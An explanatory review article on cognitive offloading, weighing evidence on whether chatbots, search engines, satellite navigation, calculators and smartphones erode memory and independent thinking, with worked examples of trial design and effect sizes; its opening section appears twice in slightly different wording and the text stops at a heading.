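# Cognitive offloading to AI and independent thinking: the evidence, the remedies and the debate over "digital nutrition"

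## What is cognitive offloading, and how would erosion be detected?

Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an external tool to reduce the mental work that a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the standard definition, which covers any physical action that changes how much information a person must process. Tilting your head to look at a rotated picture counts, and so does setting a reminder on a phone. People did this long before they had computers, but interest in it has grown because of chatbots such as ChatGPT and the worry that people who let a machine think for them will get worse at thinking.

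Gilbert's stock example of cognitive offloading, in the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, is the shopping list. The list stores the items and the shopper does everything else. A calculator goes further by performing an operation, but its user still has to decide which numbers to multiply and notice when the answer is absurd. For someone choosing between a better salary and a shorter commute, a chatbot can list the considerations, weigh them, recommend a job and give reasons, so that the person only has to agree. "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours," Risko told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*.

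Whether this difference matters is disputed. Calculators once caused similar alarm, but the evidence was reassuring. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' problem-solving. They also explain why this finding may not apply to AI. Earlier tools stored information and calculated while people composed the thought, but a generative system can do the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, draws the same contrast and uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The calculator studies are therefore a good guide to the effects of chatbots only when people use them like calculators and still decide for themselves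 what the problem is.

Philosophers who defend the "extended mind" view would count a well-used notebook as part of its owner's thinking, but the empirical question is what the owner can do without the notebook.

Any erosion could affect a great many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT alone, so comparing the two figures does not give a reliable growth rate. Use at work is more uneven. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page tracking US employees, reports that 16% used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In technology companies, 44% used it daily. Use is more common among students, at least in Australia, where nearly 80% report using AI, according to Lodge and Loble (2026)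 in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*.

None of these figures measures offloading. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each use an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a core argument. They would look identical in a usage survey. Asking people directly helps a little. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in mental effort. But these users were judging their own effort, which is different from ability.

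### Four meanings of "erosion"

People who say that AI erodes thinking may mean that users do worse once the tool is gone. This is the easiest claim to test and often the least alarming. Someone without their phone can't recite the numbers stored in it, even though there is nothing wrong with their memory. Poor unassisted performance doesn't by itself show what caused it.

One possible cause is that the person never acquired the skill. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, imagine a trainee radiologist who learns to read scans with an AI assistant and never develops the keen eye that unaided training would have produced. Medical writers now call this never-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person once had, as when the trainee's supervisor, who used to read scans well unaided,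 comes to rely on the AI and gets worse at it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both concepts to Berzin and Topol, and a third, mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's errors as part of the skill.

Deskilling may be hard to notice in oneself. A surgeon who stops operating knows that they are out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant sees a run of successful operations and, as Macnamara and colleagues point out, has little reason to ask how those operations would have gone without it.

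The broadest claim is that people become less willing to work through problems or question answers in any area of life. A loss of basic mental capacity is a separate claim, and the case for it looks weak. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, draw on research into cognitive training, which generally finds that practising a mental task improves performance on that task and does little for anything else. If practice does little to raise general ability, it would be odd for a lack of practice to lower it much. On this view, people stand to lose particular skills.

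That argument seems right to me as far as capacity goes, but it doesn't reach disposition.

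## What is cognitive offloading, and how would erosion be detected?

Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an external tool to reduce the mental work a task demands. The standard definition, from the psychologists Risko and Gilbert in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), covers any physical action that changes how much information a person must process. Examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. People did this long before they had computers, but interest in it has grown because of chatbots such as ChatGPT and the worry that people who hand their thinking to a machine will get worse at thinking.

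Gilbert's example, in the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, is the shopping list. The paper holds the items and the shopper does everything else. A calculator takes over an operation as well, but its user still has to decide which numbers to multiply and notice when the answer is absurd. Now take someone choosing between a better salary and a shorter commute. A chatbot can list the considerations, weigh them and recommend a job, with reasons attached, and the only work left is to agree. "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours," Risko told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*

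Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. The evidence on calculators, the obvious precedent, is reassuring. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But they suggest that generative AI may not follow this pattern, because it can compose the thought itself, while earlier tools stored and calculated and left the composing to people. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics learning, draws the same contrast and uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The calculator studies are therefore a decent guide to the effects of using a chatbot like a calculator, but a poor one to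 the effects of letting it decide how to solve the problem.

Philosophers of the "extended mind" would count a well-used notebook as part of its owner's thinking. To detect erosion, researchers would still need to test what the owner can do without it.

That question now concerns many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) counted more than 800 million for ChatGPT alone, so comparing the two figures doesn't give an accurate growth rate. Use at work is more uneven. According to Gallup's tracking page *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In the technology industry, 44% used it daily. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and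 Loble, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of Australian students say they use AI.

None of these figures measures offloading. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each call on an AI ten times, one to polish language and the other to generate a core argument. A usage survey would record them as identical. Asking people about their effort helps a little. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in mental effort. But people are judging their own effort here, and effort is different from ability.

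### Four meanings of "erosion"

People who say that AI erodes thinking may mean only that users do worse once the tool is gone. This is the easiest claim to test and often the least alarming. Poor performance without the tool doesn't show what caused it. For example, someone whose phone is taken away can't recite the numbers stored in it, even though their memory is fine.

One possible cause is that the person never acquired the skill, which is usually called never-skilling. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, imagine a trainee radiologist who learns to read scans with an AI assistant and never develops the keen eye that unaided training would have produced. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person once had, as would happen if the trainee's supervisor, who could read scans well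 twenty years ago, had since relied on the AI and lost the ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with mis-skilling, in which people absorb the AI's errors and learn the skill incorrectly.

Deskilling may be hard to notice. A surgeon who stops operating knows they are out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant sees successful operations and, as Macnamara and colleagues point out, may never consider how those operations would have gone without it.

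The broadest claim is that people become less disposed to think, meaning less willing to work through a problem or question an answer in any area of life. People easily confuse this with a loss of basic mental capacity, for which the case looks weak. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, draw on research into cognitive training, which generally finds that practising a mental task improves performance on that task without broadly improving anything else. If practice does not raise general ability, a lack of practice is unlikely to lower it much. On this view, people stand to lose particular skills.

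That argument is persuasive about people's capacity to think, but it doesn't address their disposition to do so. Gilbert, who doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling, told Pillay that maps reduced the incentive to memorise routes but left the ability intact. People could keep all their abilities and still stop using them. To detect that, researchers would have to leave AI available and observe whether people still think for themselves, whereas a test of deskilling requires taking AI away from people whose skill had been measured beforehand.

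### What each kind of study can show

The cheapest study design is a correlational survey. Researchers ask people how much they use AI, measure their thinking with a test or questionnaire, and check whether the two are related. If heavy users score lower, AI may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also use AI more, or age, schooling or occupation may affect both. Statistical adjustment can account for background factors the researchers recorded, but it can't easily show whether AI use affects thinking or the reverse. When thinking is measured by questionnaire, people whose skills have declined without their noticing won't report the decline.

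A before-and-after comparison measures performance once before AI is introduced and once after. Unlike a single survey, it can show change, but it cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of whatever else changed in between. The best-known example compares doctors' colonoscopies before and after their clinics adopted AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, critics objected that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. A comparison group that never received the AI would have helped.

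A randomised trial that tests people without the tool does better on both counts. Researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough gap at the end can be attributed to the assignment. In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues described such a trial only as a thought experiment, and they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on eight randomised experiments.

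Even these experiments leave a gap, because Fan distinguishes the help that researchers assign from the mental work that participants end up doing. A trial that gives half its participants a chatbot can show that access made a difference. Researchers often also report that the chatbot harmed participants who asked for answers but not those who asked for explanations. That second finding is a correlation, because participants chose how to use the chatbot, and keener learners may have chosen explanations. Researchers assigned the type of help in only three of the eight experiments.

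Trials are also small and mostly short. The largest ones Fan reviews have about a thousand participants. AI companies have logs of millions of conversations, but these contain no information on what users can do without AI. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds a particular shortage of studies that follow adults and professionals over time. Claims about how a decade of AI use affects a person, for better or worse, therefore rest on extrapolation.

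### Worse than controls, or worse than before?

An invented example shows how the results of a sound trial can still mislead. Two hundred students sit a mathematics test marked out of 100, without AI. They are randomly assigned to two equal groups, which practise for six weeks, one with a chatbot and one without. Both groups then sit a second test of equal difficulty, again without AI. In Fan's notation, K₀ is unassisted ability at the start and K₁ is unassisted ability at the end.

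| Group | Start, no AI (K₀) | During practice | End, no AI (K₁) | Change (K₁ − K₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 80, with AI | 56 | +6 |
| Control | 50 | 65, without AI | 62 | +12 |

With the chatbot, the AI group scores 15 points higher than the controls. Without it, the group scores 6 points lower than the controls but 6 points higher than it did at the start, which is half the improvement it would have made without AI. That loss counts as never-skilling. It would be deskilling if the group had finished below its starting score of 50. A newspaper could truthfully report that students who used AI scored 10% lower, and many readers would wrongly conclude that AI had made them worse at mathematics.

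Had the researchers skipped the first test, they would still have found the 6-point gap, and the lottery would still justify attributing it to the AI. But they could not have told whether the AI group's score had risen or fallen to 56. This matters most in studies of learners, because the controls keep improving. Among experts whose skill has levelled off, the controls stay roughly where they were, so "worse than controls" means nearly the same as "worse than before". Testing only the AI users, before and after, can also mislead. If both groups forget 5 points' worth of algebra over a summer, researchers without a control group would mistake ordinary forgetting for an effect of the AI.

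Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how much students differ from one another anyway. The usual yardstick is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 15 points, then

d = (56 − 62) / 15 = −0.4.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that about 66% of the control group score above the AI group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two groups' scores still overlap heavily.

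Effect size also determines how many people a trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.4 at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about 100 people in each group. A d of 0.2 requires about 400 in each, and a d of 0.1 nearly 1,600. Fan treats 0.4 as typical of the existing trials but recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 in studies of ordinary coursework, where use is messier. Few studies are anywhere near that size. Fan cites a systematic review of 56 studies in which only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power. This is a reason for caution about both reassuring and alarming findings. A trial with 50 people per group will miss a true effect of 0.2 about five times in six, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there was no difference.

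### Why easier practice can teach less

Learning researchers have a long-standing explanation for why the group with the better practice scores learned less. Some kinds of effort, which they call desirable difficulties, slow learners down during practice but improve what they retain. Examples include trying to recall a fact before looking it up and finding your own mistakes. Lodge and Loble describe the generation effect, in which students who have to produce a word from a cue remember it better than students who only review it. On this account, effort is part of how a skill forms, so an assistant that removes the effort also removes some of the learning.

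But a lot of difficulty, such as that caused by confusing instructions or bad page layouts, uses up attention and teaches nothing. Lodge and Loble therefore distinguish beneficial offloading, such as having an AI check an essay's grammar so that the student can concentrate on the argument, from detrimental offloading, such as having it write the essay. Whether offloading is beneficial depends on what the student is meant to learn, so having an AI check the grammar would be detrimental in a grammar lesson.

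Work can also be too difficult to help a learner. Fan cites a semester-long trial in which students who were only prompted to reflect on their work were less likely to revise it than students whom the AI told what to fix. Learners can't easily judge this themselves, because a clear, confident explanation is easy to read, and people tend to mistake ease of reading for learning.

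## What did search engines, satellite navigation and reminders do to memory?

People used digital tools to remember things for them long before chatbots, so researchers have had longer to study the effects. The most famous study, *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) by the psychologists Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, used four experiments to support two claims. The first is that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet. The second is that people remember less of what they expect to find again on a computer, and tend to remember where it is instead. Both are often called "the Google effect", which causes confusion because the well-known failed replications concern only the first.

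### The Google effect

To test the first claim, the researchers gave undergraduates easy or hard trivia questions and then showed them words in red or blue. The students had to press a key to identify each word's colour while keeping a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions they were especially slow to respond to words like "Google" and "browser", compared with words like "hammer". The researchers inferred that the hard questions had made the students think of computers, so the computer words distracted them.

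In 2018, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* that they had repeated 21 experiments, including this one. Thirteen replicated, but this one did not. The original effect was a correlation of 0.37. In the new sample of 234 people it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the sample gave about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Traders in a prediction market had put the odds of a successful replication at about even.

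Sparrow objected that the team had changed the experiment. She had given students a new six-digit number with every word, while the replication used one number for a whole block. She had also collected her data in 2006, and thought that her computer words, which included search engines such as Lycos, were now obsolete. The team had asked her for materials and comments beforehand and received no reply. To address her objections, Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, used a new number with each word and up-to-date words such as "WhatsApp". He tested 117 people in Germany and analysed 89, excluding the oldest quarter to get closer to Sparrow's student sample. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words. Hesselmann calculated that his data were about five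 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

The first claim is therefore probably false, or true only in conditions that nobody has managed to recreate. The experiment behind it did not measure memory, however. Camerer and colleagues repeated only the first experiment in each paper to report a significant effect, so they did not rerun Sparrow's memory experiments.

In those experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer, believing that it would either save or erase them. They remembered more of the statements they expected to lose. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found the same effect in two experiments, but only when a practice round had first shown participants that the computer really did save their work. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. It therefore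 looks more like a reasonable decision about what is worth remembering than like damage to memory.

The effect may not have much to do with Google either. Nobody in these experiments used the internet, and the British Psychological Society pointed out that people might have done the same with notebooks, or after telling the statements to a friend. A 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, offers some evidence on real searching. According to The Hechinger Report, people who googled a topic learned less than people who read the same information on a screen. The paper's explanation is that people don't bother to store information when they see how easily they can find it again. But searching also takes attention that reading doesn't, which could account for some of the gap.

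None of this justifies the phrase "digital amnesia". *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, traces the phrase to surveys commissioned by Kaspersky, a cybersecurity firm. Kaspersky sells antivirus software, and its report also warned that 58% of respondents used none.

### What offloading costs, and what it frees

If people memorise less because looking things up is easy, they should memorise more when looking things up is harder. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) tested this with 172 students in Tübingen, who had to copy arrangements of 12 pictures of everyday objects on a tablet. They could never see the original and their copy together, so they had to choose between memorising several pictures at once and going back repeatedly to look. Half could look back instantly, and the rest had to wait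 two seconds each time.

Students who could look back instantly did so more often than those who had to wait, 3.6 times per arrangement against 2.3. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds against 55 (excluding the enforced waits), and made no more mistakes. Everyone then took a surprise memory test. On average, the students who had looked back freely put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait (a Cohen's d of about 0.4).

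The waits may have given students time to rehearse. Another experiment, with 172 new students, dropped the waits and controlled the offloading directly. The researchers forced half the students to copy one picture at a time, which leaves almost nothing to remember, and let the other half choose. They also warned half of each group that a memory test was coming. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 12, that students later put in the right place.

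| | No warning | Warned of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Forced to offload | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who had to offload remembered less than half as much as those who could choose, but they nearly caught up when students were warned about the memory test. What people retain therefore depends heavily on whether they are trying to learn, not just on whether they offload. Among students forced to offload, those who knew about the test spent 45 seconds on each arrangement, compared with 35 for those who didn't, which cancelled out the time that offloading had saved. It is also unclear whether people who expect a test will choose to offload less, since warned students did so in one experiment but not in another.

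Saving information on a computer can help people learn something else. The psychologists Storm and Stone asked volunteers to study a list of eight words in a computer file, either save or close the file, and then study a second list. As Scientific American reports, people remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first. This didn't happen when the first list had only two words, presumably because so few words hardly interfere with learning more. It also didn't happen when students thought the saved file might not survive, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports the same benefit in three further experiments. In the third, people also remembered the saved words less well, which matters if they later need those words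 without the file.

### How many reminders are too many?

In most of these experiments the researchers set the conditions for offloading, but in everyday life people decide for themselves and may offload too much or too little. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Gilbert and his colleagues measured this and what they found.

Participants see numbered circles in a box on a screen and drag them in order to the bottom edge. A few circles briefly appear in a different colour, which means they must go to another edge when their turn comes. Participants can either try to remember these exceptions or set a reminder by immediately moving the circle next to the edge where it has to go, much as people leave a parcel by the front door so they don't forget it. People typically get 50–60% of the exceptions right from memory and 90–100% with reminders.

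On some rounds the researchers forbid reminders and on others they insist on them, which gives them both accuracy figures for each person. On the remaining rounds the participant has a choice. Every exception they get right from memory earns 10 points, while every one they get right with a reminder earns a smaller number, between 2 and 9, that changes from round to round. Suppose someone gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory will then earn them 6 points per circle on average, so they should use reminders whenever these pay more than 6 and rely on memory whenever they pay less. In general,

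optimal switching point = 10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders).

The researchers then use the person's choices to work out the point value at which they actually switch to reminders. If their optimum is 6 points but they already prefer reminders at 5, they are using too many. Because the optimum depends on the person's own accuracy, someone with a poor memory can set reminders constantly without overusing them.

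Most studies find that people overuse reminders slightly. In *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested 600 people, who scored an average of 59% from memory and 96% with reminders. Each item recalled from memory earned 10 points, so at those averages reminders were the better choice when they earned more than about 6.2 points per item. Participants started choosing reminders about half a point below that, a small effect (d = 0.21).

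One reason could be that they misjudged their memory. Their predicted scores were on average 3.6 percentage points below their actual scores. If everyone had acted exactly on a prediction that far off, they would have switched about 0.4 points too early, which is most of the error. Beliefs do have some influence on how many reminders people set. In one of Gilbert's earlier experiments, people who expected to do badly set more reminders, even though people's predictions bore no relation to how well they remembered. Misjudgement can also work in the other direction. In Boldt and colleagues' study, people with more compulsive traits tended towards overconfidence and set fewer reminders.

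But people's misjudgement of their memory can't fully explain their misuse of reminders. The correlation between the two was only 0.2 in strength, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. And in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, training made people better judges of their memory without reducing their overuse of reminders, although an earlier study had reduced it. The paper suggests other motives, such as avoiding effort or not wanting to look stupid. If those are the real reasons, "overuse" is a slightly unfair word, because the optimum is based only on points, and a person who would rather lose half a point than strain to remember isn't necessarily making a mistake. Habit may matter too, since *Get the unbalance right* cites evidence that people offload more if they were allowed to earlier.

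These experiments can't show whether years of setting reminders would make anyone's memory worse. Finding out would require a study that follows the same people over time.

### Satellite navigation

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used satellite navigation over their lives, then had them find their way around virtual environments without it. The heavier users did worse. Three years later, the researchers retested only 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more between the two tests showed a steeper decline in spatial memory that relies on the hippocampus, a brain region people use to form mental maps.

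This is closer to evidence of deskilling than anything in the laboratory studies because it measures change within the same people, but it is still weak. Nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, and people who were already losing their way more often had a good reason to switch it on. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that the heavy users had not turned to GPS because they felt they had a poor sense of direction. That partly answers the objection, but it relies on people judging their own navigation accurately. And with only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can create or hide a trend.

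A causal effect would not be surprising, given what Grinschgl and colleagues found about people who offload without trying to learn. Few drivers following spoken directions are trying to learn the route. But any such effect would be on the skill that the device takes over, and the study gives no reason to think that these drivers became worse at remembering anything else.

### Calculators

Calculators provide the strongest case against worrying. Children use them while still learning the skills that the calculator replaces, which is when never-skilling ought to occur, and there are enough classroom studies to pool. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of these studies, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003).

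Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at mathematics with pencil and paper. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back the average pupil's basic skills. Ellington found clear gains when pupils could use calculators in tests as well as in lessons. Results were mixed when tests excluded calculators, but she found no sign that using them had hindered pupils' mathematical skills.

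The tests without calculators are the relevant ones here because only they measure unassisted performance. They support the conclusion that calculators did little or no harm to what most pupils could do without them. This is a weaker claim than "calculators improve mathematics", but it is still an impressive result, because calculators do the sums that pupils are supposed to be learning to do.

The likely explanation is that the pupils kept practising. Their teachers still taught arithmetic and set exercises alongside the calculator, whereas drivers get no such lessons in finding their way. If this is right, the calculator studies show that a tool can be harmless when someone makes sure people still learn the skill, but they are much less informative about tools people use without a teacher.

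### How far do the losses spread?

It would be more worrying if offloading one task made people worse at others. Grinschgl and colleagues happened to collect some evidence on this when they gave students two tests of working memory between the copying task and the memory test. In the first experiment, students who had offloaded more did about as well on both as students who had offloaded less. But the students had spent less than an hour copying pictures, so the tests could not have detected a slow decline.

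The evidence over longer periods is only correlational, and it points the other way. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This doesn't show that technology protected them, since people whose memory is failing may give up their devices, and healthier or richer people may be more likely to own them. Still, if everyday digital tools did serious general damage, one would expect some sign of it in a group that large, and heavier users should not have the lower risk.

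For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 937 papers that documented or proposed negative effects. They acknowledge that this method rules out any conclusion about the net effect. They describe the effects on memory as typically small but consistently negative, though such consistency is expected in a collection of papers about harms. They also accept that broader reviews often find trivial overall effects and that fears of widespread "digital dementia" are greatly exaggerated.

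The evidence on these older tools suggests that people lose the particular thing they offload, at least when they aren't trying to learn it, but gives little support to a general decline. Someone who relies on a search engine or a satnav may fail to learn a fact or a route, and can usually manage without either. But if people offload the weighing of evidence, a loss limited to that ability could still be serious.

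## Did smartphones change how people think?

Smartphones put the search engine, the map and the reminder into one device that people carry everywhere. They also brought feeds, games and messages, which compete for the attention that mental work needs without doing any of that work. Test scores in many rich countries began to fall around the time most teenagers got smartphones, and several well-known writers think the phones are to blame.

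### The case from falling scores

In *Have Humans Passed Peak Brain Power?* (2025), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that people have become less able to apply the intelligence they have, though he accepts that the biology of the human brain has not changed in a decade. He points to falling test scores among teenagers and adults, and to a growing share of American 18-year-olds who say they have trouble concentrating. He suspects the cause is how people now use the internet, scrolling through endless feeds instead of choosing something to read and finishing it.

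In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues mainly that smartphones and social media harmed teenagers' mental health, but he also lists fragmented attention among the harms, along with lost sleep and lost time with friends. He argues that children who grew up with smartphones from the early 2010s faced constant interruptions in the years when they should have been learning to concentrate.

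Much of the evidence comes from PISA, a set of tests given to 15-year-olds every few years by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Average reading scores in its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates to about a year and a half of learning. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points, or just over a year.

For adults, the main source is PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. Marginal Revolution's *Have humans passed peak brain power?* (2025) quotes Burn-Murdoch's finding from the survey that a quarter of adults in high-income countries, and 35% in the United States, can't "use mathematical reasoning when reviewing and evaluating the validity of statements". But the survey's results are more mixed than this suggests. Between the early 2010s and 2023 rounds, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, while numeracy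 improved in eight countries.

### Do phones fit the pattern?

The timing of smartphone adoption fits the decline in reading better than the declines in science and mathematics. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows that reading scores peaked around 2012, when smartphones were spreading fast. Science scores peaked in 2009. Mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply, which counts against the view that phones weakened reasoning in general, because teenagers had owned them for years by then.

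IQ scores fit the smartphone explanation less well. *The Flynn effect* (Lee) describes gains of about three points a decade in industrialised Western countries during parts of the twentieth century. In some countries the gains later stopped or reversed, and the best evidence on when and why comes from Norway, which tested nearly all its young men for military service. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found that scores began to decline with men born in the mid-1970s, who took the test in the 1990s. Younger brothers also scored lower than older ones, so immigration can't explain the decline. Smartphones can't explain how it started, because they weren't yet common, although they could have made it worse.

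Smartphones also spread almost everywhere, while scores moved in different directions. Over the decade to 2025, PISA reading scores trended down by about 60 points in Norway, the Netherlands and Iceland, down by 7 in Britain and the United States, and up by 34 in Türkiye. Even within one country, the size of the decline depends on the test. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on America's own national assessment fell by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both reading and mathematics at about age 13 between 2013 and 2024. The American decline in PISA was 0.1 standard deviations or less, based on a standard deviation of about 100 points.

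The pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation for the decline after 2018. The students who took PISA in 2025 were 10 or 11 when it began. But the length of school closures doesn't predict how reading scores changed. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading score fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks, and its score didn't change significantly. A lasting habit of missing school may have mattered more. The share of children aged about ten who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

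Schools have changed too. Teachers told the OECD they spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, compared with 13% in 2018. Burland and colleagues mention two other possible causes in the United States, the spread of educational software and weaker pressure on schools to raise test results. Migration looks less important, since the OECD finds that changes in who attends school don't account for the overall decline.

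Students may also be trying less hard. PISA has no consequences for those who take it, and in most countries students reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. They gave more answers that were both fast and wrong, and their performance dropped most in the later parts of the test. If lower effort caused the drop in scores, the drop overstates any loss of ability. That would still be consistent with Burn-Murdoch's claim, which is about how far people apply their abilities. But teenagers who make little effort on PISA might still concentrate on an exam that has consequences for them.

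The best evidence for a problem with attention is that, between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts and held up best on questions that only required them to find one piece of information. Phones could have caused this by making it harder to concentrate for long, but so could anything else that led teenagers to read fewer books. Teenagers already enjoyed reading less in 2018 than in 2009, and their parents seem to enjoy it less too.

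The OECD concludes that many small factors probably combined, including heavier use of digital devices, though it doesn't claim to have shown a direct link. That seems a fair reading, since the trends are good evidence that something went wrong but can't show how much of it phones caused.

### Does a phone distract people who aren't using it?

Experiments can give better evidence, because the researchers decide who has a phone nearby. The most famous one tested whether a phone impairs thinking even when it is silent and nobody touches it. In *Brain Drain*, Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) reasoned that people's own phones attract their attention automatically, much as their own names do. Resisting that pull would use up mental resources needed for other things, even if people never consciously thought about the phone.

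The researchers told undergraduates to silence their phones and randomly assigned them to leave the phone face down on the desk, keep it in a pocket or bag, or leave it in another room. The final sample of 520 students then took tests of working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Scores fell as the phone became more noticeable, according to UT Austin's *The Mere Presence of Your Smartphone Reduces Brain Power, Study Shows*. A further experiment found that the phone's presence lowered scores most among people who depended most on their phones, but did not affect sustained attention. The study became a favourite of smartphone critics such as the writer Cal Newport, who described it in *Do smartphones make us dumber* (2020).

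The "brain drain" effect has not held up well. *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* repeated the second experiment with the same tasks and found no difference between the phone locations. Hartanto, Lua and colleagues then combined 33 studies with 4,368 participants in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*. The average effect was a Cohen's d of −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.01. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, even an effect of −0.06 would lower scores by less than one point. People who depended heavily on their phones did no worse than others.

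Some results point the other way. *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance* (Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg, 2023) reports an experiment in which people aged 20 to 34 did worse on a concentration test when a phone was present. *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (Böttger, Poschik and Zierer, 2023) also reports an overall negative effect, from 22 studies. But it pools studies of phones in use with studies of phones that were merely nearby, so its average is weak evidence about the effect of mere presence.

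The largest analysis, Parry's *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?* (2024), covers 7,093 people. Parry ran six separate meta-analyses for different mental functions and found an effect only on working memory. Ward told Scientific American that this supported the idea that phones interfere with working memory in particular. The result matches part of his original prediction, but he had also predicted an effect on fluid intelligence. Even if no effects existed, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. Žnidarič and colleagues add that the brain-drain literature is highly susceptible to publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

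A silent phone on the desk therefore probably makes little or no difference. This conclusion doesn't cover a phone that buzzes or one that its owner keeps picking up. Žnidarič and colleagues report that even brief interruptions from a phone impair sustained attention.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

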